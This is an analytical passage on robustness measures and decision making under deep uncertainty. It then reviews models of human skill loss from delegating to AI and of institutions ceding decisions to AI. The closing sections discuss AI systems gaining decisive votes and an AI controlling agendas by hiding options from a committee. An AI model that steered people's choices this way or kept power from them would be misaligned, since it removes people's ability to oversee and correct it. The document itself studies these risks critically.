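The share of futures in which a policy meets a standard is one of several common measures of robustness. Analysts call it a satisficing measure, after Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Another is the worst case, a policy's lowest score in any future. A third is worst-case regret, which the minimax regret rule minimizes. The table shows all three measures for three discharge policies, using invented scores.

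| Policy | Low inflow | Medium inflow | High inflow | Futures with a score of 5 or more | Worst case | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy discharge | 12 | 7 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate discharge | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Light discharge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 8 |

Heavy discharge meets the standard in the most futures, light discharge has the best worst case, and moderate discharge has the smallest worst-case regret. The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of measure. If the town lowers the standard from 5 to 4, light discharge meets it in all three futures instead of none.

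McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by splitting every measure into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to use the raw score, the regret, or only whether the policy passed. The analyst then chooses which futures count, from the single worst to all of them, and finally how to combine the results, for example by averaging. Two measures tend to rank policies alike if they make the same choices at these steps, or if the same policies do well in all the futures they use. If one policy beats another in every future, none of the three measures in the table can rank it below the other.

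In their three case studies, how often two measures ranked a pair of policies in the same order depended heavily on the problem. For 72 plans to expand Adelaide's water supply, the worst case and worst-case regret agreed on only 46 percent of pairs, about what chance would give. For 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, judged by how well they prevented floods, the same two measures agreed on 98 percent. An analyst can therefore check whether the choice of measure affects the ranking before debating which one to use.

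Where the choice of robustness measure matters, McPhail and colleagues advise basing it on the kind of decision. A pass mark suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret suits planners who also worry about overspending on capacity they will not need. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the worst futures deserve. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) classify robustness frameworks by features such as how they generate policies and sample futures. McPhail and colleagues report that Herman's team compared two regret measures with two satisficing ones and found that the choice could significantly change which policy ranked highest, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

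An irreversible threshold exposes a weakness in each measure. A pass mark treats every failure alike. In the lake study, the policy with the lowest phosphorus scored zero in the futures it was designed for because it earned the town too little, so it ranked level with a policy that crossed the critical level. A town can recover from low earnings by discharging more next year, but it cannot undo a tipped lake. Under the worst-case measure, if the ensemble contains a future in which no policy can prevent tipping, every policy gets its lowest score there, and the ranking depends on small differences between those scores. Such a future has little effect on regret because all the policies perform about equally in it, but regret can heavily penalize caution in a future where caution proves unnecessary.

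### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, measures robustness as a distance. The analyst starts from a best estimate and finds how far the true values can move from it before the policy first misses its standard.

If the best estimates are b = 0.42 and a natural inflow of 0.02, a steady discharge of 0.016 keeps the lake safe until the natural inflow passes 0.030, about 50 percent above the estimate. A discharge of 0.020 reduces that margin to about 32 percent. The town can then decide whether the extra income is worth the smaller margin, without needing probabilities or a list of futures.

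McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison because they consider it unsuited to deep uncertainty, where parties often cannot agree on a best estimate. Info-gap measures robustness only near one such estimate. If the best estimate of the inflow were 0.03, the margin for a discharge of 0.016 would shrink from 50 percent to about 1 percent. They also object that the method lets all the uncertain factors deviate from their estimates at the same rate. In the lake, letting b fall by the same percentage as the inflow rises cuts the margin from 50 percent to about 9 percent, but nothing in the problem suggests the two errors should be equal. An analyst can choose other rates, but has to justify them.

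RDM samples the whole range instead, so it can reveal failures far from anyone's best estimate, but the share of failures it finds depends on the ranges sampled. Info-gap avoids this problem because it sets no outer limits. For a factor that people can estimate fairly well, the distance to the first failure is useful and probably easier to explain than a box. McPhail and colleagues report that when Roach and colleagues compared info-gap in 2016 with the share of futures that meet a standard, the choice of measure greatly affected the trade-offs decision makers saw.

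### A decision rule, or a way to set up the decision?

This analysis does not settle which policy the town should choose. After millions of trials, the town has 399 policies, several robustness measures that may rank them differently, and no agreed way to choose among the measures. Someone trained in decision theory may consider the method incomplete because it lacks this final step.

Helgeson, a philosopher, agrees that these methods often have no recognizable decision rule, but argues that they mostly help set up the decision problem. Decision theory starts from a table with the available acts down the side, the possible states of the world along the top, and a consequence in each cell. Its rules are for choosing a row. They give little guidance on how to come up with the rows and columns, which may be the hardest part under deep uncertainty. Scenario discovery supplies columns by dividing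 thousands of futures into a few groups that matter for the decision. Many-objective search and adaptive planning supply rows that nobody had thought of.

This account fits RDM well but the measures of robustness less well. Worst case and worst-case regret both rank the policies from best to worst, as a decision rule does. Singh and colleagues also used such a rule. As their compromise, they chose the policy whose lowest score on any of the five goals was highest, a choice they call ad hoc. Much of the compromise policy's success in the tests came from that choice, since the same search also produced the policy that tipped the lake in a third of the futures.

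Helgeson describes drawbacks to building the table this way. Decision theorists want each cell to hold one definite consequence, but a box from scenario discovery holds a mixture. In the renewable energy study, 28 percent of the futures in the "failing" box were not failures. The boxes also describe where one particular policy fails, so the columns may suit that policy but be a poor basis for judging its rivals. RDM analysts can reply that they repeat the exercise for different policies. But this produces several partial views of the problem, and decision theorists generally expect deliberation to end with one final version.

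Defenders of expected utility can accept all of this help with the table and still use their own rule to choose from it. Singh and colleagues object that the rule needs a single probability distribution, which the town does not have, and that people dislike bets with unknown odds. Defenders can answer that this dislike does not by itself justify rejecting the rule, and that the lake study tested expected utility unfairly. Its policy failed because the researchers chose it by assuming an average inflow of 0.02 and then tested it with 0.03. Someone unsure about the inflow would have included that uncertainty in the probabilities.

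A rough calculation supports the defender. The lake can take a steady discharge of at most 0.026 if the natural inflow is 0.02, and at most 0.016 if it is 0.03. Under the study's utility formula, with a clean lake at the start, the larger discharge yields slightly more utility over the century than the smaller one if the inflow is 0.02. If the inflow is 0.03, it yields less, by more than fifty times that difference. Someone maximizing expected utility would therefore prefer the smaller discharge if they thought the high inflow was more than about 2 percent likely.

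Perhaps for this reason, the dispute sometimes makes little practical difference. Lempert and Collins compared expected utility, precaution and RDM on the lake problem in 2007, and McPhail and colleagues report that the three gave similar results, though some suited particular audiences or circumstances better. But Garry Peterson and colleagues had already given both sides reason for caution in 2003, when they showed that a town that maximizes expected utility can make its lake collapse periodically if it is unsure where the threshold lies. Assigning probabilities to possible states protects the town only if those states include the dangerous one.

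However, the defender's answer works only for a single decision maker. Two town council members who put the chance of the high inflow at 1 and 10 percent would choose different policies. If they still disagree after looking at the evidence, neither expected utility nor RDM gives the council a way to choose between their estimates.

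## Models of people losing skills they delegate to AI

Two models from 2026 apply the idea of a tipping point, like the lake's, to people who delegate tasks to AI. In both models, people who practice less lose skill, and people with less skill delegate more. A small difference at the start can therefore determine whether they keep the skill or lose it. One model follows a single learner and the other a population. Both teams varied some of their models' assumptions, but neither used scenario discovery.

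### A learner who relies on whatever works better

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a learner who faces many similar tasks, such as homework problems. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best possible unaided work. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks the learner hands to the AI, which has a fixed skill θₐ on the same scale. An outside evaluator, such as a teacher, grades all the work. The error is (1 − θ)² on a task the learner does alone and (1 − θₐ)² on a task the AI does. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

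rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the learner gains skill from tasks done alone and loses it through delegated ones. Δ sets the strength of the loss. In the second, delegation rises when the AI makes smaller errors than the learner and falls when it makes larger ones. κ sets how quickly the learner responds. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

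If delegation never changed, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With the default Δ of 2, a learner who always delegated 30 percent of tasks would end up with a skill of 0.54, whether they started as a novice or an expert.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable end states. The learner either has full skill and delegates nothing or has no skill and delegates everything. Between these states lies a saddle point, where skill and delegation would stay constant if undisturbed, but almost any small disturbance leads to one of the end states. At the saddle point, the learner is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share of (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). A curve through this point divides the possible starting points into two basins, one for each end state. Huang and Vishnoi proved that there is only one such curve and that it never slopes downward, so a more skilled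 learner can start with at least as much delegation as a less skilled one and still reach full skill.

With the default values (θₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. A learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and initially delegates 20 percent of tasks overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it. A learner who starts with the same skill but initially delegates 30 percent improves only to about 0.43, because delegation rises at the same time and soon leaves too little practice. This learner's skill then falls toward zero.

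A better AI lowers the curve, so more learners end up without the skill. For any learner who delegates at all, some level of AI skill below 1 would put them in the low-skill basin.

### Short-term gain and long-term loss

Huang and Vishnoi also compare the learner with an imaginary twin who starts with the same skill but has no AI. If the AI is better than the learner at the start, the learner may do better than the twin for a while, but eventually falls behind for good. The proof splits the difference in their errors into two parts:

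(1 − p) · (learner's own error − twin's error) + p · (AI's error − twin's error)

The first part is never negative, because the twin has practiced more. The second is negative only while the AI is better than the twin. The twin keeps improving toward perfect skill, so it must eventually overtake the AI. After that, the learner makes larger errors than the twin on both kinds of task.

The second learner in the example starts with an average error of 0.33, against 0.36 for the twin. The twin overtakes the AI after about 0.74 units of model time. In the long run, the learner's error settles at the AI's level of 0.25, and the twin's approaches zero. The learner's work therefore ends up worse than the twin's but better than it was at the start, even though the learner can no longer do any of it.

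The result depends on the assumption that practice alone leads to perfect work. If practice could raise the twin's skill only to 0.8 and the AI's skill were 0.9, a learner who delegated everything would do better than the twin permanently. The theorem therefore applies to tasks that people can eventually do better than the AI, and there may be fewer such tasks as AI systems improve. The loss of skill doesn't depend on this assumption.

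### Slower reliance and other remedies

One possible remedy is for learners to adjust their reliance more slowly (a lower κ). Huang and Vishnoi show that this helps learners who are less skilled than the AI, because they get more practice before delegation builds up. If κ were 0.5 instead of 3, the second learner in the example would overtake the AI and keep the skill. But slower adjustment can harm learners who are already better than the AI and delegate too much, because they take longer to cut back.

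Under another remedy, which Huang and Vishnoi call conservative updating, the learner reduces reliance faster than usual (twice as fast in their example) whenever the evidence goes against the AI. This enlarges the high-skill basin only for learners who are already more skilled than the AI, because the others never see such evidence. It would make no difference to the second learner, who never overtakes the AI, and novices would need some other protection.

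Making delegation less attractive does help novices. Huang and Vishnoi add a fixed amount to the AI's error when the learner compares it with their own error. The amount could represent the value the learner places on keeping the skill, or extra steps an employer requires. Adding 0.11 makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 seem like one with a skill of 0.4. The curve at the second learner's starting skill then rises from roughly 24 percent delegation to 43 percent, which is enough for the learner to keep the skill. A teacher could get the same effect by penalizing AI-written work. With the penalty used in the paper, the teacher would have to detect about 44 percent of that work.

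### Other versions of the learner's equations

Huang and Vishnoi changed the equations in several ways and found two basins almost every time. When the AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, the model reduces exactly to the original, with a suitable average for the AI's skill. If learners overestimate the AI, the low-skill basin grows. The evidence for two basins is weaker when learners have two skills or make random errors in judging performance, because it comes mainly from simulations.

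Two versions of the model weaken the trap. In one, learners also learn by studying the AI's work, so the low state is no longer zero skill. When this learning is as strong as the decay, skill settles at half the AI's level. In the other, the quality of AI-assisted work depends partly on the user's skill, so learners have less reason to delegate. When quality depends entirely on the user's skill, the feedback disappears.

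The model has not been fitted to data from real people. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate its parameters from repeated tasks, including randomly chosen ones that the learner must do without AI, but they demonstrate the procedure on invented data. They also describe results that would count against the model, such as early reliance having no effect on later skill among people who started at the same skill level.

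### A critical level of AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a whole population. H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of AI, all between 0 and 1:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D) · [γ(K − H) + δD̄]

People learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β through the ones they delegate. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn some capability even when they have none left. Delegation grows when AI is more capable than people, with a sensitivity of γ. It also grows through social pressure, which has strength δ and depends on the average delegation in the population, D̄.

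Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation between them. Everyone started with a capability of about 0.80 and delegated about 10 percent of tasks. In the main experiment, the researchers ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K from 0.50 to 0.99. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The researchers define the critical capability, K*, as the value where human capability falls most steeply, and put it at about 0.85.

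Park and colleagues also estimate K for real AI systems by dividing each system's scores by human scores on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that AI passed the critical level years ago. They treat the estimates as upper bounds, because tests may overstate what AI can do at work, and they call K* a hypothesis derived from the model.

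In a second experiment, they combined 50 values of K with 35 crisis rates from 0 to 25 percent. The crisis rate is the chance at each step that AI fails and everybody has to work without it. They ran each of the 1,750 combinations ten times, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of combinations as 2,400. More frequent crises raised the K at which capability collapsed. At a K of 0.90, capability ended at 0.13 with no crises and at 0.35 with a crisis rate of 25 percent.

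Required practice had a similar effect. At the same K, and with a background crisis rate of 5 percent, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but people still lose more than half of the capability they started with. Only the strictest requirement tested, 40 percent, kept capability above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for resilience.

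### Why the simulated population tips below K = 1

In the deterministic version, the state with full capability and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1, but the simulated population collapses when K is around 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to randomness, which can push some people across the boundary between the two basins while the full-capability state is still stable. When these people delegate, they add to the social pressure on everyone else.

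The equations predict a collapse at K = 0.85 even without randomness, though randomness may contribute. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the saddle at this K is at a capability of 0.94 and a delegation of 9 percent. The simulated people start with less capability and more delegation than that, so they fall in the basin that leads to collapse. The full-capability state is still stable, but they start too far away to reach it.

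From the same starting point, the deterministic equations also collapse at a K of 0.80, where the simulated population mostly keeps its capability, so by this calculation the equations tip first. Park and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the equations predict larger losses than the simulation, because differences between simulated people let some keep practicing. The simulation also includes the background crises and a "scope" of 0.7 (the share of tasks that AI can do), neither of which appears in the printed equations.

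K* therefore depends partly on where people start. When Park and colleagues started the deterministic version with capability at 0.95 and delegation at 2 percent, capability stayed close to 1 for every K below 1. Under these equations, a profession whose members are highly skilled and rarely delegate when they adopt AI could use a much better AI than K* suggests without losing much skill.

Park and colleagues also claim that the collapse is practically irreversible. They estimate that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get back to 0.5. But this estimate assumes that every step is as slow as the first, when learning actually speeds up as capability returns. Solving their equation gives about 92 steps. Capability takes about as long to fall from 0.80 to 0.05 when people delegate everything, so relearning is not much slower than forgetting. People stay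 in the collapsed state mainly because they have no reason to stop delegating.

### Where the decay rates come from

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields. For each, they took one reported decline and one length of exposure and calculated

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

The researchers acknowledge that the formula always fits perfectly when there is one data point and one unknown. The table lists what they used, based on their own descriptions of the source studies.

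| Reported finding | Entered as | β | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% lower without it than a control group | 17% decline over 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | They may have learned less rather than forgotten more |
| 19 endoscopists found growths at a 21% lower rate once AI was removed | 21% decline over 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | The rate may also depend on which patients came in |
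| Use of satellite navigation correlated at −0.68 with the change in spatial memory | 30% decline over 36 months | 0.01 per month | A correlation does not give the size of a decline |
| 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness | 38% decline over 240 months | 0.002 per month | The share who fail is not the average loss of skill |

The endoscopy study is the closest match for the model because it compares the same doctors before and after they started using AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' study of students supports the claim that people who delegate get less practice, but that concerns the learning term, not β. Park and colleagues describe the range of rates as 25-fold, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month.

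None of these rates determines K*, because the threshold depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, and the four calculations set the learning rate at 1 instead of estimating it. The main simulations use a β of 0.03 per step and a learning rate of 0.05, but the length of a step is not defined.

Park and colleagues estimated both rates from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school tests, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores with only three parameters, which all the countries share. Shared parameters cannot explain why some countries score higher than others, so the fit presumably starts from each country's first score, and much of the 95 percent may simply reflect that high-scoring countries tend to keep scoring high. Curricula and demographics also changed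 over those years, which included the pandemic. The researchers say that their analysis cannot establish a cause, and that the data are evidence about the model's rates but not its threshold.

### What the sweeps varied and what they assumed

| | Learner model (θ, p) | Population model (H, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | AI skill, Δ and κ, one at a time; starting skill and delegation | K alone; K with the crisis rate; γ with δ; other parameters mostly one at a time |
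| Held fixed | The remaining parameters, at default values | In the sweeps of K, all the other rates, the scope and the starting point |
| Structural choice behind the result | Delegation follows performance, with no minimum of practice | Delegation follows the gap between K and H, and social pressure only increases it |

In both models, the two basins come from the equation for delegation. If delegation is held constant, each model has only one stable level of skill. A study that varied every number but kept these equations would therefore find the trap somewhere in almost every ensemble.

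The predictions of other models can depend heavily on a single structural choice. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. People rebuild this ability through exploration, at a rate proportional to its current level raised to some power. Battu assumes a power above 1, which makes a weak ability especially hard to rebuild. With the paper's example values, including a power of 2, an ability of 0.04 shrinks even after people stop using AI, because exploration adds 0.005 per unit of time while decay removes 0.006. With a power of 0.5, exploration would add 0.65 per unit of time, and the ability would recover quickly. Battu notes that any power below 1 gives smooth recovery instead of collapse.

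Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated 1,000 people who always used AI, never used it, or used it half the time. People with AI never outperformed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This remained true when the researchers removed all loss of skill and when they varied other parameters. It changed only when they added a term that let human skill improve the assisted work, a change that no sweep of the original parameters could have produced.

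### What scenario discovery would add

A scenario discovery study would vary all the uncertain factors at once. For the learner model, these would include the AI's skill, the strength of decay, the speed of adjustment, the learner's starting levels of skill and delegation, and how much people learn from the AI's work. Park and colleagues used 17,500 runs to map two factors. The same number of runs could cover 1,750 futures that differ in every factor, with ten runs each to average out the randomness.

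The factors interact, so it is important to vary them together. The table gives the share of tasks a learner can delegate at the saddle, calculated from the formula above.

| | Weak decay (Δ = 0.5) | Strong decay (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI skill of 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| AI skill of 0.8 | 33% | 11% |

A rule that kept delegation below this share would let every learner eventually overtake the AI. A 30 percent cap would work in three of the four cases but fail in the fourth, where the AI is good and skills decay quickly. Changing one factor at a time, starting from the case with weak decay and an AI skill of 0.5, would miss this failure.

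The study would also need to state what counts as failure. K* marks where capability falls fastest, not where it becomes too low, so it can't serve as the criterion. At a K of 0.85, average capability is still 0.59. Park and colleagues draw lines at 0.5 and 0.3 in different charts, and capability crosses both between a K of 0.85 and 0.90. An analyst could define failure as an average capability below 0.5 after 200 steps, but would have to decide whether to apply this to the average of the ten runs or count how many runs fail.

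PRIM could then look for boxes with high coverage and density. A box might set minimum values for AI capability, the forgetting rate and initial delegation. Neither paper reports such an analysis. A map of K against the crisis rate shows where capability collapses when everything else has its baseline value, but not whether K is still the most important factor when the baseline is wrong. The ensemble could also vary the equations, but PRIM handles such either-or factors poorly, so an analyst might do better to search each version separately.

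Finally, the analyst would test every policy in the same futures. Park and colleagues tested required practice only at a K of 0.90, with the other parameters at their baseline values. Huang and Vishnoi mapped each remedy separately, using the same default parameters. Neither paper shows whether a penalty for delegating would still work where required practice fails, or which policy has lower regret.

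Calculating regret would require a measure of output as well as skill. If only skill counted, banning AI would be the best policy in every future of the learner model, because the twin without AI always has at least as much skill. The learner model's average error already measures output. The population model has no such measure, so Park and colleagues base their claim that required practice has a favorable ratio of benefits to costs on a rough estimate of lost productivity made outside the model.

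### From lost skill to lost control

Both models have a variable for skill but none for control. People often control work they cannot do themselves. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane but can choose where to go, and a company's board can dismiss an accountant without being able to prepare the accounts. People can also lose control while keeping the skill, for example if a contract or the need to keep up with a faster competitor prevents them from taking the work back.

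Losing a skill can weaken control in two ways. People may no longer notice the AI's mistakes, or they may notice them but be unable to do the work themselves. Di Santi and Florida touch on the first problem, writing that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, can undermine the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. The learner model mostly omits this problem because an evaluator grades every task correctly, however little skill the learner has left. In one variant, less skilled learners judge performance less reliably, but the AI's errors still influence how much they delegate. If the evaluators also delegated their work to AI, learners could lose the correction that accurate grades provide.

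The second problem depends on how long people can manage without the AI. In the population model, capability ends at about 0.16 when K is 0.90 and about 0.05 when K is 0.95. If people then stopped using AI completely, the equation for H implies that they would need about 32 steps to get back to 0.5 in the first case and about 57 in the second. A society that could cope with 40 steps of poor work could take the tasks back only in the first case, although it would have lost most of its skill in both. A failure criterion for control would therefore need at least a minimum standard of work and a time limit, and both are uncertain.

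Even this calculation assumes that people decide to stop and that everyone complies. Only a crisis or a practice rule makes them stop, and the researchers impose both from outside the model. Whether anyone would still have the authority to impose such a rule depends on how institutions delegate their own decisions.

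## Models of institutions handing decisions to AI

A ministry or bank that hands its decisions to an AI system may still have skilled staff, but they may lack the authority to take those decisions back. Three models from 2026 deal with this kind of delegation by institutions. One describes a government whose capacity to decide declines year by year. Another classifies decision-making bodies by who has the power to settle a vote. The third shows why competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group. The models define failure differently, partly because researchers disagree about what losing control means.

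### What counts as losing control

Suppose a city lets an AI system set its budget for ten years and then returns the job to the council. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts any loss of human influence over decisions, infrastructure or the future as disempowerment, which would include those ten years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also requires that people permanently lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, which excludes this case because the council regained control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of lost agency that includes effects on individuals, such as feeling disempowered or becoming cognitively enfeebled. Whether the city's case meets that definition depends partly on how the ten years affected councillors and residents.

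*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain it. During its ten years, the city's people would have little influence but might have a high probability of regaining it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that its main value may lie in defining the problem, and the definition affects much of what a modeler needs to measure. If loss of control must be permanent, a simulation that stops after 30 years cannot show it, but the analyst can withdraw the AI at the end of each run and time the recovery, as one could with lost skill in the population model. An analyst who accepts the broader definition doesn't need this test and can record how much people decide each year.

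### A government that loses its capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems built to maximize attention would worsen policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people.) In this account, governments would chase one crisis after another, human deliberation would look slow and expensive beside AI, and officials would delegate more. Experts on prevention would leave or move to emergency work. Elections would continue, but people would eventually lose, permanently and without anyone intending it, the ability to challenge the AI's recommendations or update the values built into it.

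Two equations represent part of this story. C is human decision-making capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and S is the strength of the pull toward crises:

next year's C = C · (1 − δD − αu)

D = f(S, 1/C)

Here u is 1 in years when institutions leave their capacity unused and 0 in other years. Sahoo sets δ, the rate of erosion from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the rate of atrophy from disuse, at 0.09. The function f makes delegation rise as crises dominate attention and as capacity falls. An institution loses 4 percent of its capacity a year if it delegates half its decisions and keeps its people busy with the rest, and 17 percent if it delegates everything and leaves its people idle.

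In Sahoo's simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to reach a threshold below which recovery is infeasible. The paper gives no formula for f and no value for the threshold, so readers cannot reproduce this result from it. After 15 years, the institution losing 17 percent a year would have 6 percent of its capacity left, and the one losing 4 percent a year would have 54 percent. The printed equations do not show which institution would be closer to the threshold.

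Sahoo repeated the simulation with lower and higher rates. Capacity always fell below the threshold, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo takes this as a reason for confidence in the conclusion despite the uncertain numbers. But the first equation guarantees that result. Nothing in it can raise capacity, so steady delegation, however low, eventually takes capacity below any threshold.

Institutions do hire and train people, so suppose, for illustration, that they restore 5 percent of their missing capacity each year. The last column of the table shows where capacity would then settle, even with full delegation and constant disuse.

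| Scenario | δ | α | Time to threshold in Sahoo's simulation | Settling level with 5% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years | 50% |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years | 23% |
| Fast loss | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years | 14% |

A government with 23 percent of its former capacity might still be in serious trouble, but its capacity would no longer be heading for zero. Whether it could recover would depend on the threshold, so the threshold is worth exploring too. In an ensemble that varied only δ and α, every future with steady delegation would eventually fail. PRIM would have no lasting successes to separate from the failures, and the outcomes would differ only in how long failure took.

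The same gap affects the policy results. Sahoo reports that standard safeguards, such as public registers where people can contest AI decisions, delay the threshold from about 18 years to about 25 (or 25 to 35 elsewhere in the paper). Protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38. Under a full package, which also requires human deliberation on important decisions and limits how far trouble in one domain can spread to others, capacity recovers. The printed equation cannot produce a recovery, so the simulation must contain terms that the paper leaves out. Sahoo also reports that values fixed in 2026 would lead to a 68 percent "welfare divergence" by 2050, but the equations have no variable for values.

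### The evidence for the two rates

Sahoo cites many studies for the 8 and 9 percent figures, but several don't fit the claims. The paper cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, for the loss of complex skills without practice. That article is about remembering words for a few seconds, and its title rules out the kind of decay that Sahoo wants to measure. Sahoo cites Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the beast*, a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism, for capability lost when people change roles. Sahoo also cites John Donahue's 1989 book on privatization for an 8 percent yearly loss in the British prison service after private contractors took over, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

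The arithmetic is also wrong. Sahoo quotes monthly losses of 5 to 15 percent and 10 to 20 percent for individual skills, then writes that scaling them to a year gives 8 to 12 percent. But a loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year. The same appendix later converts the monthly figures to 60 to 95 percent a year and calls the chosen 9 percent conservative. The monthly figures don't support 9 percent, whether or not they apply to institutions. If they did apply, a government that stopped using its capacity would lose nearly all of it within two or three years.

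Sahoo also compares the model with American budgets, reporting that federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and did not return to its old level when the economy recovered. The paper describes these sums as about 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, which would put the whole federal budget at about $175 billion, when it was actually several trillion. Perhaps they are percentages of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are right, spending fell by only about 2.8 percent a year, much slower than either baseline rate. Because AI was not allocating the money, the comparison bears at most on the claim that crises crowd out prevention, and not on the effects of delegation.

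An analyst could still use the model by treating both rates as unknown, sampling them from zero upward, and adding a recovery rate. The estimate of 15 to 20 years should not be treated as a forecast.

### Who can settle a vote

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The central concept it uses from that theory is the decisive coalition: whenever all members of such a coalition prefer one option to another, the group must prefer it too. *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters and Reverse Mathematics* attributes this definition to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left.

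Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that chooses between two options by majority vote, any three members can decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, each with three members. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Members | Minimal coalitions | Size | People only | Mixed | AI only |
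|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so only the third metric changes. With two AI members, people can still decide without them, but only if all three people agree. With three AI members, people cannot decide anything on their own.

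Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee abolished two seats and left three people, any two could settle a vote. Every coalition would still consist of people, but each decision would need fewer of them.

In the third pathway, agenda control, an AI system shapes which options people see. Suppose all five committee members are people who prefer plan A to B or C, and an AI system draws up the shortlist. If it lists only B and C, the committee will choose one of them in a free vote, and a count of coalitions at the voting stage will give the same result as before. An analyst can correct for this by treating the shortlist as part of the decision. For a plan to pass, the AI must list it and three people must vote for it, so every minimal coalition now has four members,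 one of them the AI. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know which options were missing.

### The end state and the missing clock

According to Moon and Boudreaux, the erosion of agency has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the terms of *Graph Aggregation* (2016), the winning coalitions are then that coalition and every larger group containing it. For example, if a committee has three people and two AI systems, and a proposal passes exactly when both AI systems support it, the people's votes cannot affect any result.

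This condition alone does not identify the cases people fear. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, all five members, yet each member has a veto. A committee of five independent AI systems voting by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, although no person has any say. A useful failure criterion must therefore account for who belongs to the coalitions. One candidate is that no coalition made up only of people is decisive. In the table, this happens when the third AI joins the committee.

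A stricter criterion would require that AI members can also decide without any people. Under majority rule with five members, the two criteria give the same result. But if the committee needs four votes and has two AI members, people cannot pass anything without an AI's vote, though they can still block the AIs, which need two human votes. The power to block may matter most for an army deciding whether to launch an attack, while a government that has to respond to an emergency also needs the power to act.

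The definition of a coalition does not make the end state permanent. Boudreaux expects it to last for three reasons that are not part of the mathematics: the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. Each reason is a claim about how institutions change over time that an analyst could write as an equation.

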